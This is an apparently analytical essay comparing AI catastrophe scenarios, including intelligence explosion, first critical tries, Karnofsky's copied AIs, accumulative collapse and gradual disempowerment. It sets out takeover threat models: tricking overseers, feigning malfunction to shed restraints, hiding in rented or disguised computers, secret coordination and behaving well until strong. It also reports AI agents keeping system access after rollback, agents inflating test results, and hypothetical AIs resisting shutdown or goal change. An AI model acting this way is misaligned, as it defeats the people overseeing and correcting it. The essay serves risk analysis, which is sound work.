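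This contrast depends partly on the level of detail. An AI-aided pandemic also requires a chain of events, any of which could fail. Barrett and Baum also describe more than one route to an intelligence explosion, with several ways to build a seed AI and six ways takeoff could happen. Many companies might try, and one company's caution would break only its own chain. Breaking the chain everywhere would prevent only a catastrophe caused by an intelligence explosion, since attackers could still misuse an AI that never improved itself.

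### Time to react

Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one too fast for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff as one slow enough that they can. The speed of takeoff affects which safety methods could work. Some researchers have suggested shaping an AI's goals with rewards and punishments as it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child. That would require a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, people would have to rely on whatever the developers had built in at the start.

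Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe what people could do with more time. Safety researchers today have to guess what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may be useless. In a slow takeoff, they would know much more about the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also grow to match or exceed concern about climate change, and bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. If there were 200 times as much work and each piece were three times as valuable, the benefit would be 600 times as large. Competitors would also have time to catch up, so less would depend on whether one particular AI was safe.

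Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude from this that people should generally try to slow takeoff, because a slow one is safer. But they think safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because so little other work would get done in time that each contribution would matter more. They worry that people who follow the second piece of advice will forget the first. In their example, an AI partly modelled on the brain would be especially dangerous in a fast takeoff because it would be hard to understand. But it might also have trouble improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so it could be the better choice overall.

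Time is a poor way to separate the two dangers because some early catastrophes would be faster than most takeoffs. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in hours, and a shared software flaw could shut down several power grids in minutes. A two-year takeoff would be slow by comparison. For wars and blackouts, people have to do most of their work beforehand, by installing manual controls or agreeing on ways to check whether an alarm is false. They can prepare for an intelligence explosion too, but they know less about what they are preparing for, and that may be a bigger problem than speed.

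More time also helps only if people use it well. If AI spread gradually for years without a disaster, warnings might become less convincing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that AI could begin to overwhelm institutions before it surpasses human ability, and people would need those institutions to deal with later risks.

There may also be a trade-off between time before takeoff and time during it. Barrett and Baum note that an earlier seed AI would probably run on slower computers and so improve more slowly. But its developers would have had less time to learn how to make it safe.

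### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because people who fail to align a superintelligence will not survive to try again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects that people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Instead, he expects the first superintelligence to depend on early, clumsy safety methods. He compares these to the complicated mathematical function that researchers used in neural networks for decades before they found that a much simpler one worked far better.

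Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, supports the claim with examples from engineering. One is from 1982, when NASA sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Engineers had included the update system so they could correct mistakes from Earth, but this mistake disabled that system.

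In 1993 NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics well and could test parts on Earth, but no test there could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers can safely experiment only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, and then have to hope that the results also apply to one that could. Similarly, you can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a thief might return the ten dollars to get a chance to steal the billion.

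Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky denies holding the second view. They disagree about whether people can learn enough beforehand. The spacecraft show that careful engineers sometimes miss a fatal problem, but other missions reached Mars and worked, so these examples can't settle the question.

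The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, argues that having only one try is not alarming if failure is very unlikely. A small science experiment near a supervolcano is technically such a try, because if it somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake. People also sometimes do complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by practising in similar but safer conditions until they were confident. To worry about alignment, one therefore has to believe that failure is reasonably likely and that safer practice won't prepare people well enough.

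Carlsmith places the first critical try at the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, an attempted takeover would fail, but afterwards people are safe only if AI chooses not to attempt one. People may not know when that moment has come, and they may face the same test again whenever someone builds a more powerful system.

Most people picture an AI takeover that one AI could carry out alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure this never becomes possible by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system. An intelligence explosion would make this harder if one AI gained power much faster than everyone else.

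People might need powerful AIs to keep each other in check, but those AIs could perhaps cooperate to take over. Preventing them from communicating secretly might stop this for a while, though probably not once they were far more intelligent than people. Even without cooperation, an event such as a war could give many AIs an opportunity to seize power at the same time, each for its own purposes. People would have a better chance if the attempts were spread out. If one AI escaped in one country and another did so elsewhere six months later, people might have dealt with the first before the second escaped.

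Some researchers hope to make failures easier to recover from. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes building and testing safeguards that would let developers catch and fix a misaligned model after creating it. If the safeguards worked, developers could learn from a failed attempt. But the safeguards would have to work against the misaligned model itself, and developers could test them safely only on weaker models. The proposal is for early systems with general abilities, where the gap between those weaker models and the misaligned one is smallest.

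One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether people ever get more than one try at preventing extinction. They get only one try at preventing any disaster that nobody survives, such as an engineered virus that kills everyone. Early AI catastrophes seem different because most would leave survivors who could learn from them.

Having only one try also doesn't determine who wins. Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop Germany in 1940, as an example of a plan that people could not revise in time. Another reader pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. An AI whose takeover attempt failed might not get another chance either, if people shut it down and became more careful. People are therefore at a disadvantage mainly if they understand the AI much less than it understands them.

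### Resistance to repair

A misaligned superintelligence might well plan to sabotage efforts to stop it, because keeping people from correcting it would help it achieve almost any goal. A virus can mutate, but it doesn't study the people trying to stop it or plan to sabotage a vaccine factory.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI agents with faulty objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans. A survey of the debate by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains the reasoning. Some things are useful for many purposes. An AI that wanted only to prove mathematical theorems could prove more of them with money and computers, and none if people switched it off. It might therefore try to gain resources and prevent a shutdown without any hostility towards people. It could have a similar reason to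 resist being given a different goal.

This could happen even if developers did not choose a dangerous goal. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that developers rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to steer in circles and collect points instead of winning the race. People could easily correct it because it had no way to stop them.

Barrett and Baum suggest that a superintelligence might escape its restraints by persuading or tricking the people in charge, finding a way to affect the outside world that they had overlooked, or pretending to malfunction so that they removed the restraints to repair it. Barrett and Baum assume that nobody could change its goals after takeoff. That may be too pessimistic if the AI cooperated with being corrected, a property researchers call corrigibility.

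Critics question whether AI would resist at all. According to Bales and colleagues, Drexler thinks people can build highly capable AI that doesn't pursue goals in the relevant sense. Ben Goertzel argues that the goals developers are likely to produce matter more than what would help with most imaginable goals. People choose the training methods and data, so an AI's goals may be far from random.

The legal scholar Peter Salib suggests that an AI might see self-improvement as a risk and avoid it if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successors. An AI determined to protect its goals might then refuse to start an intelligence explosion. However, its developers could use a more obedient system to do the research, so its refusal would not reliably prevent one.

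Resistance is also not unique to superintelligence. Terrorists can keep their plans secret and choose a pathogen for which no vaccine exists, and hackers look for another way in when a company repairs a weakness. One of OpenAI's agents has already shown a weak form of resistance by keeping its access to an organisation's system after its changes had been undone. Accidents involve no resistance, while human attackers may be about as clever as the people trying to stop them. A superintelligence could be cleverer than all of them, so even a plan that would defeat any human group might fail against it.

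### Recovery

After most disasters, survivors still have some of their knowledge, tools and institutions, and no one is deliberately stopping them from rebuilding. After an AI takeover, the AI might have good reason to stop them, because people who recovered might switch it off or build a rival. A human dictator eventually dies, but an AI could copy itself to new computers and stay in power indefinitely.

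In 2002 Bostrom called global disasters that fall short of an existential catastrophe "endurable". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the bar for an existential risk as unnecessarily high, because it puts events that cause suffering across the whole planet in a lesser category. Such disasters are endurable only for humanity as a whole, not for the millions of people they might kill.

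Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that existential risks are hard to manage because people are used to learning from mistakes. After a disaster, people can see what went wrong and have the political will to prevent another. Scientists also measure small probabilities through repetition. To measure a risk of about 1% accurately, Ord suggests, they might need at least a thousand cases, about ten of which end badly. Humanity can't gather such data about its own extinction, so it has to act on less certain evidence and might overreact.

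But a permanent loss could also happen without an intelligence explosion. A lasting totalitarian regime could cause one, and so could a catastrophe Ord describes, environmental damage so severe that people remain foragers forever. Conversely, Barrett and Baum assume in their model that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage is not in itself a catastrophe. They recognise that many people would disagree, because humanity would no longer control its future. Still, a superintelligence that ruled in people's interests would be very different from one that killed them.

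The argument is therefore that people would probably recover from most early catastrophes, but probably not from a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence.

### Continuing risk and transition risk

Some dangers build up for as long as a situation lasts. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth by 2030, for example, is higher than the chance that one will hit by 2029. Other dangers come from a change, such as creating a superintelligence. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* apparently introduced this distinction, calling the first kind "state risks" and the second "step risks". Ord calls step risks "transition risks" in *The Precipice*. State risks can be called continuing risks for clarity.

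Early AI catastrophe is mostly a continuing risk. As long as attackers can use dangerous AI and defences remain weak, every year brings another chance of an attack. An intelligence explosion is closer to a transition risk, because the outcome depends largely on how well people prepare before it starts.

The distinction matters for deciding how fast to develop AI, because waiting adds to a continuing risk but can make a transition safer. Suppose the chance of an early catastrophe is 0.5% a year, and creating superintelligence today would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, which safety research would lower to 5% if people waited ten years. Suppose also that a successful transition would end the continuing risk, because a well-aligned superintelligence could help people prevent attacks and wars.

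The chance of getting through ten years without an early catastrophe is 0.995^10, or 95.1%, so the continuing risk adds up to about 4.9%. The chance of then getting through the transition is 95%. Together, that makes 0.951 × 0.95, or about 90.4%, which leaves a total risk of about 9.6%. Going ahead at once would have carried a risk of 10%, so the delay barely pays. The result is sensitive to the yearly risk:

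| Risk in each year of waiting | Risk over ten years | Total risk after a ten-year delay | Total risk with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 1.0% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 10% |

A shorter wait can be better than a long one. If safety research steadily halves the transition risk every ten years, the first year of waiting lowers it from 10% to about 9.3%. That 0.7-point reduction is larger than the 0.5% risk of waiting that year. By the tenth year, waiting another year would lower the transition risk by only about 0.3 points. With these numbers, the best time to go ahead is after nearly six years, when the total risk is about 9.4%.

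The calculation treats both catastrophes as equally bad. If only one early catastrophe in ten were existential, someone who cared only about existential catastrophe would use a yearly risk of 0.05%, and a ten-year delay would reduce the total from 10% to about 5.5%. That person would be ignoring the deaths in the other nine. Much also depends on whether superintelligence would end the continuing risk. If it wouldn't, people would face that risk over the next ten years whether they waited or not, and a delay would lower the ten-year total from 14.4% to 9.6%.

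*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people alive today, for whom ageing and ordinary disease are also continuing risks. It compares creating superintelligence to performing dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, but would have 1,400 if it cured ageing. Creating it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

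This number is startlingly high, but it leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. Bostrom left them for a later analysis. In more detailed versions of the model, where safety improves over time, he often finds it best to develop the necessary abilities quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study.

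But Bostrom also warns that the pause could be dangerous. AI just short of general human ability might help people make new biological weapons, run huge swarms of drones or start a major war. The risk of an early catastrophe would then be highest when people most wanted to wait.

Neither danger fits its category perfectly. The risk of an attack can jump when a company releases a new model, which makes each release a small transition. The risks from a series of transitions can also add up like a continuing risk. If people created ten generations of superintelligence and each had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.6%, the same as for ten years at 1% a year.

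### When takeoff lasts years

The arguments from speed and the first critical try are most convincing if takeoff lasts days or weeks. In a 2025 introduction to the danger of superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, stated that AI vastly outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Critics answered that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics and programming, where AI took years to get from competent to superhuman. A defender accepted that the wording was exaggerated and suggested saying that people usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years.

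One critic replied that this would change much more than the wording. If AI roughly as good as people at programming, computer security and AI research existed for several years before superintelligence, people could use it to do safety research and to watch other AIs. The critic thought three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Defenders of MIRI's position doubted that companies would make good use of the time, and saw no reason to think AI would speed up safety research more than it sped up the race to superintelligence.

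Yudkowsky argued that a gradual takeoff would not remove the first critical try. He compared AI to a dragon that people raise inside a city. They can learn how it behaves while it is small, but one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down. Whether it grows up in a day or a decade, what they learned from the small dragon has to apply to the large one. If 24 things change as it grows, and people notice half of them early and correctly predict half of the rest, six will still surprise them.

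The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed that people could not avoid all risk, but he did not agree that they would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia despite the many differences between the two countries, so to show that safety methods would stop working, Yudkowsky would have to explain which changes would make them fail. Shlegeris was most worried that an AI would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win.

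The most important disagreement is over whether misaligned AI would make clumsy mistakes long before it could take over. If it would, a slow takeoff gives people years to find and correct them. If it instead behaves well because it expects people to catch any misbehaviour, they learn much less from extra years of good behaviour. Recent cases don't settle the question. OpenAI was slow to discover some of its agents' intrusions, and the models in Epoch AI's test made their results look better than they were, but neither case shows an AI waiting to take power.

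A slow takeoff turns several of the proposed differences into matters of degree. People would have more time to react to a five-year takeoff than to many early catastrophes. The AI's ability to resist them would grow over those years, so they could overcome it at first and might become unable to only later. The risk of losing control would also accumulate during the takeoff. At 3% a year, for example, it would reach about 9% over three years and 14% over five, so a slower takeoff would be safer only if people used the extra time to reduce the yearly risk.

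A narrower version of the "first critical try" argument still applies, however gradual the takeoff. AIs may at some point become able to defeat people for the first time. A slow approach would give people more practice before then, but it wouldn't let them try again if they lost.

The difference in recovery is the most defensible because it doesn't depend on speed. A takeover that took ten years could be just as permanent as one that took a day. But that permanence comes from the AI's hold on power, and an AI that took power without an intelligence explosion might be just as hard to remove.

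## Whether AI could take power without an intelligence explosion

Organisations are already more powerful than any individual and, in many ways, more intelligent. The people in charge of firms, cities and nations sometimes lose control of them, yet no organisation has destroyed the world. In 2017 the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about foom, argued that the same would probably be true of AI. If so, an AI that went wrong before an intelligence explosion might do great harm, but the rest of the world could stop it and recover.

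### Hanson's case for ordinary controls

Hanson saw no reason why law, competition, social norms and politics should stop constraining organisations once they ran on AI. Outsiders can restrain a company without approving everything it does or studying its motives in detail. If it harms people, they can take it or its owners to court. Customers can leave, other firms can refuse to deal with it, and politicians can exclude it from their coalitions. Its owners also have reason to be careful, because they lose money when they lose control of it.

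These controls work only while the rest of the world is stronger than any one organisation, and foom would end that. In Hanson's description, a small team improves the design of its AI, and the better AI helps the team find more improvements. Within hours to months, the AI becomes better than everyone else combined at stealing resources or at innovating. Courts and boycotts could not restrain it, so safety would depend on the original design. Hanson stressed that foom requires one small project to outgrow all the others, not just very intelligent machines or a fast-growing economy.

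Hanson concluded that developers should worry about controlling their own AI, but that society had a special reason to worry in 2017 only if foom was likely. The only other motive he recognised was to keep all future generations, human or artificial, under the control of people alive now. Every generation so far has lost control of the world to the next. Older people can save for a comfortable retirement but can't go on ruling, and Hanson was not sure this problem was worth solving.

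Krakovna had already argued the opposite in 2015, expecting general AI to be an existential risk even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Companies and governments have reasons to keep making AI more powerful until they reach physical limits, which are probably well above human ability. An AI could understand human values without adopting them, just as people understand that evolution favours reproduction but still eat too much sugar. It might also copy itself onto thousands of hacked computers, leaving no owner to sue. Krakovna doubted that slow progress would keep people safe, because governments might fail to keep up even with an AI that took years to reach human level.

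The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to Hanson that he doubted people's property rights would survive once AIs were far more capable than humans, whether there was one such AI or thousands. Safe AI may also cost more to build and run. If the first human-level systems were unsafe, safer ones might never catch up. And an AI that was very good at persuasion could change what people wanted to do with their property without taking it.

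Hanson answered that even real problems could wait, because the first dangerous systems would be weak, people would learn far more from studying them than from guessing in advance, and money saved in the meantime could pay for more work later. He made an exception for foom, because it would give so little warning. Others in the discussion replied that money can't always make up for lost time, since fifty average physicists could not have replaced Einstein and adding programmers to a project often speeds it up very little. Dai pointed out that AI safety lacked talented researchers more than money, so saving money would not fix the main shortage.

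Hanson also believed that general AI was far off. Dai quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson thought these numbers extreme and said he would happily bet against them. Human labour is not obsolete in late 2026, but Anthropic estimates that its AI leads about a quarter of its research. Hanson had advised waiting for real systems to work on, and these now exist.

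After the Medicare breach, Australia planned a regulator and heavy penalties, which gives some support to Hanson's argument. But the government learned of the breach almost three months late, and law and public pressure can't restrain an AI while nobody knows what it has done.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them. The argument depends on how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run it. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10^30 calculations, and that running it would take 10^14 calculations a second. The same number of calculations used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run about 300 million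 copies for a year each.

This would be over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. The copies could rent more computers with the money they earned and look for ways to run on fewer chips, so there might soon be billions of them. A reader objected that a company that had spent its whole budget on training couldn't afford to run so many. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked.

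Karnofsky set aside why the AIs would turn against people and asked only whether they could win. At first they would have to behave well, because people could attack or switch off the few places that housed most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need a base that was safe from shutdown. They might get people to rent property for them through payment, trickery or threats, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. From there they could make money, develop weapons and wait for a good moment to attack. Keeping the number of AIs low might not prevent this, since a single escaped AI could rent computers and multiply.

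The number of copies looks high for one company but plausible for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. Such counts depend heavily on the method. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives about 100,000 digital workers, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) describes as about 500 times lower than its own estimate.

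Reaching human-level skill is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A hundred million such agents could still do a lot of damage, but they would struggle to build weapons factories in secret and defeat the world's armies.

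Karnofsky's argument also requires the AIs to cooperate against people. Copies of one model would probably have similar goals, and different companies train their models in similar ways. But even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance, and an AI that expected to lose could gain by warning people. The OpenAI agents that left messages for one another on public websites cooperated, but only to finish a task.

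People can still shut AI systems down in 2026, because developers control the computers that run them. But OpenAI often took months to discover its agents' intrusions, and in that time a more capable AI might copy itself somewhere its developer could not reach.

Warnings might not help much either. Karnofsky compared an AI takeover to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they think enough others will join them. A reader replied that the defenders could also mobilize quickly for the same reason. People would have an unusually strong reason to unite, because nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, whereas many people in a civil war expect to gain from the rebels' victory.

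The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but one would be hard to avoid, because hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could all do AI research. They would take power without an explosion only if they attacked early, or if all the extra research labour produced little progress, for instance because they lacked the computing power for experiments.

### Attacks by an AI that can't win

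An AI could also cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world afterwards. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala argues that writers have paid too much attention to superintelligence. An AI needs only the abilities that an attack requires, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities. The main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Sotala writes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that these capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence.

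Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of ten million deaths or more. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. How capable an AI would have to be to gain a major advantage depends on people's defences. A country that can detect and contain outbreaks quickly is harder to attack with a virus, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. One reader of Sotala's essay concluded that work to reduce the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons also reduces the risk from AI, because a hostile AI might use either.

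Sotala argues that an AI might attack even when it would probably fail, because it might have rivals. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking power if it acts today and would have a 60% chance next year, but there is an 80% chance that another AI acts first. Waiting would give it only a 20% × 60%, or 12%, chance, so it does better to attack now. An AI might also attack only to gain enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs. Sotala imagines a period in which many AIs attack although they expect to fail, and some cause catastrophic damage before people contain them.

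People would probably recover from such attacks, since the AIs would lose. People would also learn that AIs can be hostile, which they might not learn in time if an AI waited until it was sure to win. But Sotala warns that repeated disasters could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, leaving the world less able to resist the next AI that escapes.

Developers might release an AI deliberately, although most stories about AI takeover begin with an escape. Sotala suggests they might do so to make money or commit a crime, because they trusted the AI or believed it deserved freedom, or because they were desperate, for example if they were dying and hoped it would find a cure. An AI could even gain control while officially only an adviser. If its advice to a company had never been wrong, few employees would risk their jobs by ignoring it.

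### Collapse from accumulated damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event on a huge scale, typically caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society over years, until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

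Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked news and constant surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust, homes are full of devices that criminals can hack, and the world economy has split into two hostile blocs. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and few people believe what their governments tell them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have been a serious but temporary crisis.

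One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can disrupt economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors would fail to rebuild with no hostile AI to stop them. Accumulative collapse therefore seems more like a slower-building version of the early catastrophes described above than like a takeover.

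It would also be harder to predict, because its causes lie in many parts of society. Kasirzadeh accepts this and argues for watching how the harms add up. The scenario is not a forecast, and Kasirzadeh notes that researchers would need simulations and historical data to test how the harms interact.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies accumulative risks as gradual loss of control, which it describes as unintentional and caused by many AIs. It puts a scenario in which AI slowly takes over the economy in the same category. But institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, while in the economic one they might work extremely well and no longer need people.

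### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of that second outcome. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles, people would lose both kinds of influence.

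In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages have made up around 60% for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would increasingly serve the owners of AI systems or the systems themselves.

States might change in a similar way. Some governments that rely on oil revenue pay less attention to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Rulers have also needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or join a revolt, but AI systems that replaced them might never refuse. In culture, ideas that harmed the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities. An idea that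 AIs spread among themselves could survive however much it harmed people.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, Hanson's comparison with organisations fails. Organisations have stayed under control partly because they consist of people, who can leak secrets or quit. Outside checks on them also depend on people, since courts need judges and boycotts need customers with money. If AI took over most of this work, the same laws could remain in force, but people would have much less power to enforce them.

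All of this could happen without any AI seeking power, even if each system did exactly what its user asked. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Cost adds to the pressure, because AI is getting cheaper faster than human labor can. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so work that cost $130 in one year would cost $10 the next.

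People might notice and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one system can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Citizens would then have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Early signs could also be misleading. In the economic model Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise at first because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

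The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they couldn't afford food, land or energy, because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably. The mild version resembles Hanson's picture of an older generation in comfortable retirement, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think it would still be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. It also might not stay mild, because retired people rely on younger ones to respect their savings, and Dai's doubts about property rights apply here.

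A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that power would more likely end up with a few people, or with plainly misaligned AIs, than slip away from everyone. If AIs did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask whether they were about to lose control and get an honest answer. Defenders of the original argument reply that leaders who held back to keep control would lose to others who didn't. The objection is a good reason to doubt that all of humanity would lose power. It is less comforting for people outside the ruling group, because a dictator with a loyal army of machines wouldn't need their work or consent.

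Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe how harms reinforce one another but leave out how people fight back. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing their jobs could lead people to strike, ban some uses of AI or vote for a new government long before AI had made them powerless.

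This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. But it is strong for the early years, when people would still have jobs and votes and could shut down a factory by striking. A backlash might not be peaceful, however. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. Resistance might therefore prevent gradual disempowerment but still cause a serious conflict.

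Gradual disempowerment can also fall between the two standard categories. An AI that could replace people in nearly every job could also do AI research, so by the time most people had lost their influence, AI would probably be doing most of the work of improving AI. This would no longer count as an early AI catastrophe, but AI ability need not have risen rapidly either. In the simple model of the software loop, progress slows if r is below 1, even when AI does all the research. AI could then take decades to overtake people and still leave them without power.

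### How the scenarios compare

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin distinguished seven well-known takeover scenarios by whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one AI or many take control, and what goals the AIs have. They counted a scenario as a takeover if AIs with goals that people would not want ended up making the most important decisions about the future, even if there was no fight.

Christiano described two of the gradual scenarios in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. In one, people tell AIs to improve things that people can measure, such as reported crime, and the AIs get better at improving the figures instead of people's lives. In the other, AIs learn to seek influence, behave well while they are weak, and stop obeying during a war or disaster, when people are least able to respond. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a "production web" of automated companies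 that trade mainly with one another and gradually use up the water and air that people need. Critch's "flash economy" is a faster version. The table also includes the scenarios discussed above.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in ability? | AIs in control | Their goals | What would make the loss permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI becomes superintelligent | Yes | One | Misaligned | It can defeat everyone else |
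| Flash economy | Yes, over months | Several | Maximum production | The AIs can defend their factories |
| One project slowly pulls ahead | No | One | Misaligned | Its own research gives it a decisive advantage |
| Production web | No | Many | Maximum production | People depend on the automated companies, then run out of resources |
| Better figures, worse lives | No | Many | Good measurements | AIs make most decisions |
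| Revolt during a crisis | No | Many | Influence | People can no longer remove the AIs |
| Karnofsky's copies | No | Many | Hostile, by assumption | The AIs have bases safe from shutdown |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Many, or a few people | May be what users asked for | Institutions no longer need people |
| Accumulative collapse | No | None | Varied | Survivors never rebuild |

Most rows involve no sudden jump, though one project could pull ahead only through a slower form of self-improvement. The number of gradual scenarios doesn't make them more likely, since anyone can invent more. Clarke and Martin mention a survey that asked researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe from AI would most probably have happened, supposing there was one. On average, they gave 16% to a sudden takeover by a superintelligence and 34% to the two scenarios from Christiano's essay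 combined. War and misuse received 26%, and other causes most of the rest. These are only opinions, but the researchers clearly did not think that permanent loss required an intelligence explosion.

An account of foom has to explain how one AI could become so capable so quickly, while an account of a slow takeover has to explain why people would keep using dangerous AI for years after the first warnings. The more control people hand over, the less capable the AIs need to be to take power. In the scenario about misleading figures, the AIs don't need any ability to seize power because people give them that power.

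People have limited their use of some dangerous technologies but not others. States have fought wars without using nuclear weapons that might have given them a short-term advantage, which suggests that people can hold back when the danger is obvious. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but emissions continued because the benefits were immediate and everyone shared the harm. AI resembles climate change more closely as long as it is profitable and its harms are small or hard to trace. If people could clearly blame a disaster on one AI system, they might react more as they did to nuclear weapons.

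### Which losses would be permanent

Human-level AIs that won a revolt could hold power permanently if they were self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Until they were self-sufficient, the people they still needed might sabotage them. An intelligence explosion would make it easier for the AIs to win, but they would not need one to stay in power.

Gradual disempowerment could also become permanent, though probably not on any particular day. People could reverse it as long as they had enough money, votes or force, but each year of dependence would make this harder. A dictatorship that relied on AI for its soldiers, police and tax revenue might also be permanent, because the usual ways in which dictatorships end, such as a mutiny or a general strike, might stop working. The AI wouldn't have to be misaligned or much better than people at those jobs.

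People would probably defeat an AI that attacked with only a major strategic advantage. After an accumulative collapse, survivors would have a chance to rebuild. Either disaster could become permanent if it did enough damage, but so could a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

Harm done before an intelligence explosion could therefore be permanent if anyone, human or AI, were left with both the power and a reason to prevent recovery. Not every such case needs a new category. A revolt by human-level AIs has much in common with a takeover by a superintelligence, since in both cases people have to detect hostile AIs and keep the ability to shut them down.

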